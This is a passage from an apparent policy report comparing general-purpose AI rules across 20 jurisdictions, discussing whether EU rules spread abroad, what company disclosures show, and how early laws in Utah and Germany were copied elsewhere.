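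Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and government websites for rules on general-purpose AI. They didn't accept news reports or summaries as sources. They recorded every provision in four areas:

- assessing risks to a whole sector or society
- evaluating models and checking claims about them
- banning certain uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches
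- reporting serious incidents

If a complete search found nothing in one of these areas, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each place.

The researchers found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Only 85 of the provisions (22%) were in binding law, and more than half of those were in the EU (26) and Brazil (18). Ten of the 20 jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own, though two of the ten, France and Germany, are bound by the EU's.

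Schwab and colleagues conclude that these governments "converge on form, but diverge on force". Sixteen of the 20 have rules or plans in at least three of the four areas. Yet outside the EU, no government in the sample legally requires developers to have their general-purpose models evaluated or AI providers to report serious incidents. Outside the EU and South Korea, requirements to assess risks appear only in bills, such as those in Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria.

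Definitions show the same pattern. Only five of the 20 binding instruments define general-purpose AI or something like it, but nearly half of the non-binding ones do. A ministry can quickly borrow a foreign definition for its strategy, and a bad definition there has few consequences, whereas somebody has to apply the definition in a binding law.

This is what we would expect if governments wanted to look up to date, but there are other explanations. A government with no AI developers in its country may reasonably prefer to regulate the banks, courts and websites that use AI, since it already has power over them. Four in five of the authorities in the sample already existed when they took on a role in AI. Schwab and colleagues treat the idea that speed caused the poor definitions as a hypothesis for others to test.

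The study may also overstate how much the rules converge. The researchers based their categories largely on the AI Act and on OECD and G7 texts, so they looked for what those texts contain. They acknowledge that this flatters the EU. It could also make other governments look more like followers than they are, because the study leaves out anything original that falls outside its four areas.

On the other hand, the 22% may understate how much these rules matter. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The central bank of the United Arab Emirates also issues guidance that isn't formally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence.

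### Whether companies carry EU rules abroad

Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) gives California's and Brazil's privacy laws as examples of governments using the GDPR as a template. The Brussels effect also works through companies, which apply EU rules to all their customers when both leaving the EU market and making a separate product for it would cost too much.

The second condition may not hold for AI. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that compliance can be split by market. Under the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had no reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. But much of what the AI Act requires is documentation. Shortlist's maker could write a risk assessment and a technical file for its German customers, then sell the identical program in Canada without them. Siegmann and Anderljung expected fixed costs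 to spread EU rules. If compliance can be split this way, those costs would do so only where the Act forces a company to change the product.

One argument is that the EU's code of practice would set a worldwide minimum for the most advanced models from companies that sign it. The code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a developer that trains a model to refuse to help with biological weapons would have to train and test a second model to offer a version with weaker safeguards outside Europe.

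Both arguments seem right about different duties. A company can easily prepare separate documents for each market. Protecting a model against theft only in Europe is almost impossible, because a thief who steals it in Texas has the same model that Europeans use. Filters that check a chatbot's questions and answers fall in between, since a company could switch them off for some countries. A company may also accept the extra cost of treating markets differently if it dislikes the rules enough. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article, notes that some US companies responded to other EU digital laws by changing only their European services.

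The argument for splitting makes an exception for advanced models, but only if the EU specifies its requirements early enough to affect how companies build them. This is one of the better reasons to regulate early, but it does little to support an early law that leaves the details for later.

EU rules can also spread through contracts. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, give the example of a Lagos company that provides credit scores to a European lender. The Act may apply to that company directly. Even if it doesn't, the lender may demand test results and the right to audit. A Nigerian bank that uses a fraud detector only in Nigeria has no European customer to make such demands, so its clients gain nothing from the EU's law.

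### What company disclosures can show

The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined information on AI from 2,973 companies worldwide and reported that 47% of those citing the AI Act were based outside the EU. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, gives the figures needed to put this in proportion:

| Group | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the data | | 2,973 |
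| Companies with a formal AI governance framework | 13% of all companies | 386 |
| Companies whose framework cites the Act | 53% of those with a framework | 205 |
| Companies based outside the EU that cite it | 47% of those citing the Act | 96 |

About 3% of the companies were based outside the EU and cited the Act. About a third of these, or about 34 companies, were American. The foundation described the effect as "not yet broad-based".

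Hajdari writes that the companies based outside the EU have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the Act covers anyone who sells AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. An American company that cites it may be preparing to obey a law that applies to it. To show a Brussels effect, the foundation would have to find companies giving customers outside the EU, such as in Chicago, protections that only EU law requires.

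Citing a law is also easier than acting on it. Only 12.4% of all the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those hadn't worked out how to carry out the reviews.

Researchers can also look for EU influence in privacy policies by comparing old versions with new ones. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of policies and 115 related documents from 11 language model providers in five countries. They identified 3,463 changes to individual sentences and compared the dates with events in the industry. Product launches and regulators' actions were the main causes of changes, though companies were often slow to respond to regulators.

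Some providers replaced the names of particular laws with broader phrases, so counting citations would miss companies that follow the AI Act without naming it. It would also include companies that name the Act but ignore it. The providers reused each other's clauses with small changes, so wording that one company wrote for one regulator could spread without governments copying each other. The documents end in August 2025, when the Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply, so they could contain only early traces of the Act and are better evidence about older privacy laws.

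Crum doubts that the Brussels effect is the best way to think about AI regulation. He prefers experimentalist governance, a theory in which governments face a common problem, try different solutions and copy selectively from each other. South Korea's threshold fits this theory fairly well, since the country combined an EU-style legal duty on advanced models with an American number. But under this theory, governments also watch how each other's rules work, and South Korea had little time to do that. The EU's duties on advanced models had applied for only about six weeks when South Korea's ministry presented its threshold.

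### Utah's digital signatures

Two older laws show how defects can spread. In 1995 Utah passed the first law on digital signatures, which prove who sent an electronic document. The sender signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. The person checking also needs to know whose public key it is, so Utah's law set up licensing for companies that vouch for who owns each key.

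The legislators wrongly predicted how people would do business online. Shoppers were happy to type in a card number and click a button. The law also treated ordinary users harshly. A user who carelessly let a thief get their secret key could be liable for whatever the thief signed, while the licensed company could limit its own liability. By comparison, American credit card holders generally risked no more than $50.

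Other governments copied Utah's system before anyone knew whether it would work. Washington State passed a similar act in 1996, and Minnesota and Malaysia followed in 1997. In 2000 Congress made electronic signatures valid nationwide and let states set different rules only if those rules didn't favour a particular technology. Utah repealed its act in 2006, but Washington kept its version until 2019. The copies could outlast the original because an unused law affects hardly anyone, so there is little pressure to repeal it.

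Utah's mistake was to pass an electronic signature law that was both early and specific. A framework law that left the choice of technology to later rules might have done less damage. This is a reasonable argument for vague early laws, though a law that recognised electronic signatures of any kind would have been clearer.

### Germany's law on online hate speech

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other illegal posts within a week. The maximum fine was €50 million. The government wanted the law finished before the September election, and parliament passed it at the end of June, less than three months after the cabinet approved the bill.

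German critics feared that companies would delete legal posts to be safe. But the law applied only to content that was already a crime under specific sections of the criminal code, and Germany has independent courts and strong constitutional protection for speech. Another government could copy the deadlines and fines but apply them to more kinds of content, without the same protection from courts and a constitution.

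Within two weeks, members of Russia's ruling party had introduced a bill with the same 24-hour deadline and the same threshold of two million users. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called it a copy-and-paste of the German law. The shared threshold is strong evidence of copying because Russian legislators had no particular reason to arrive at two million on their own. The 10<sup>26</sup> in California's law is strong evidence for the same reason. When Turkey tightened its control of social networks in 2020, its governing party also cited Germany.

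By 2019 Jacob Mchangama and Joelle Fiss, writing for the Danish think tank Justitia, had counted 13 countries that had adopted or proposed rules similar to Germany's. Freedom House rated only three of them as free. Many of these governments had already censored the internet for years and would have continued without Germany's example. Germany may mostly have given them an excuse, since European diplomats find it harder to object to a rule that a leading European democracy already has.

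An AI law could be misused in the same way. South Korea's science ministry can suspend an AI service that threatens people's safety, and the company can challenge the order in an independent court. A government without independent courts could copy this power and use it to shut down any chatbot that criticised the president. If the original law defines threats to safety vaguely, that government would have to change less of it.
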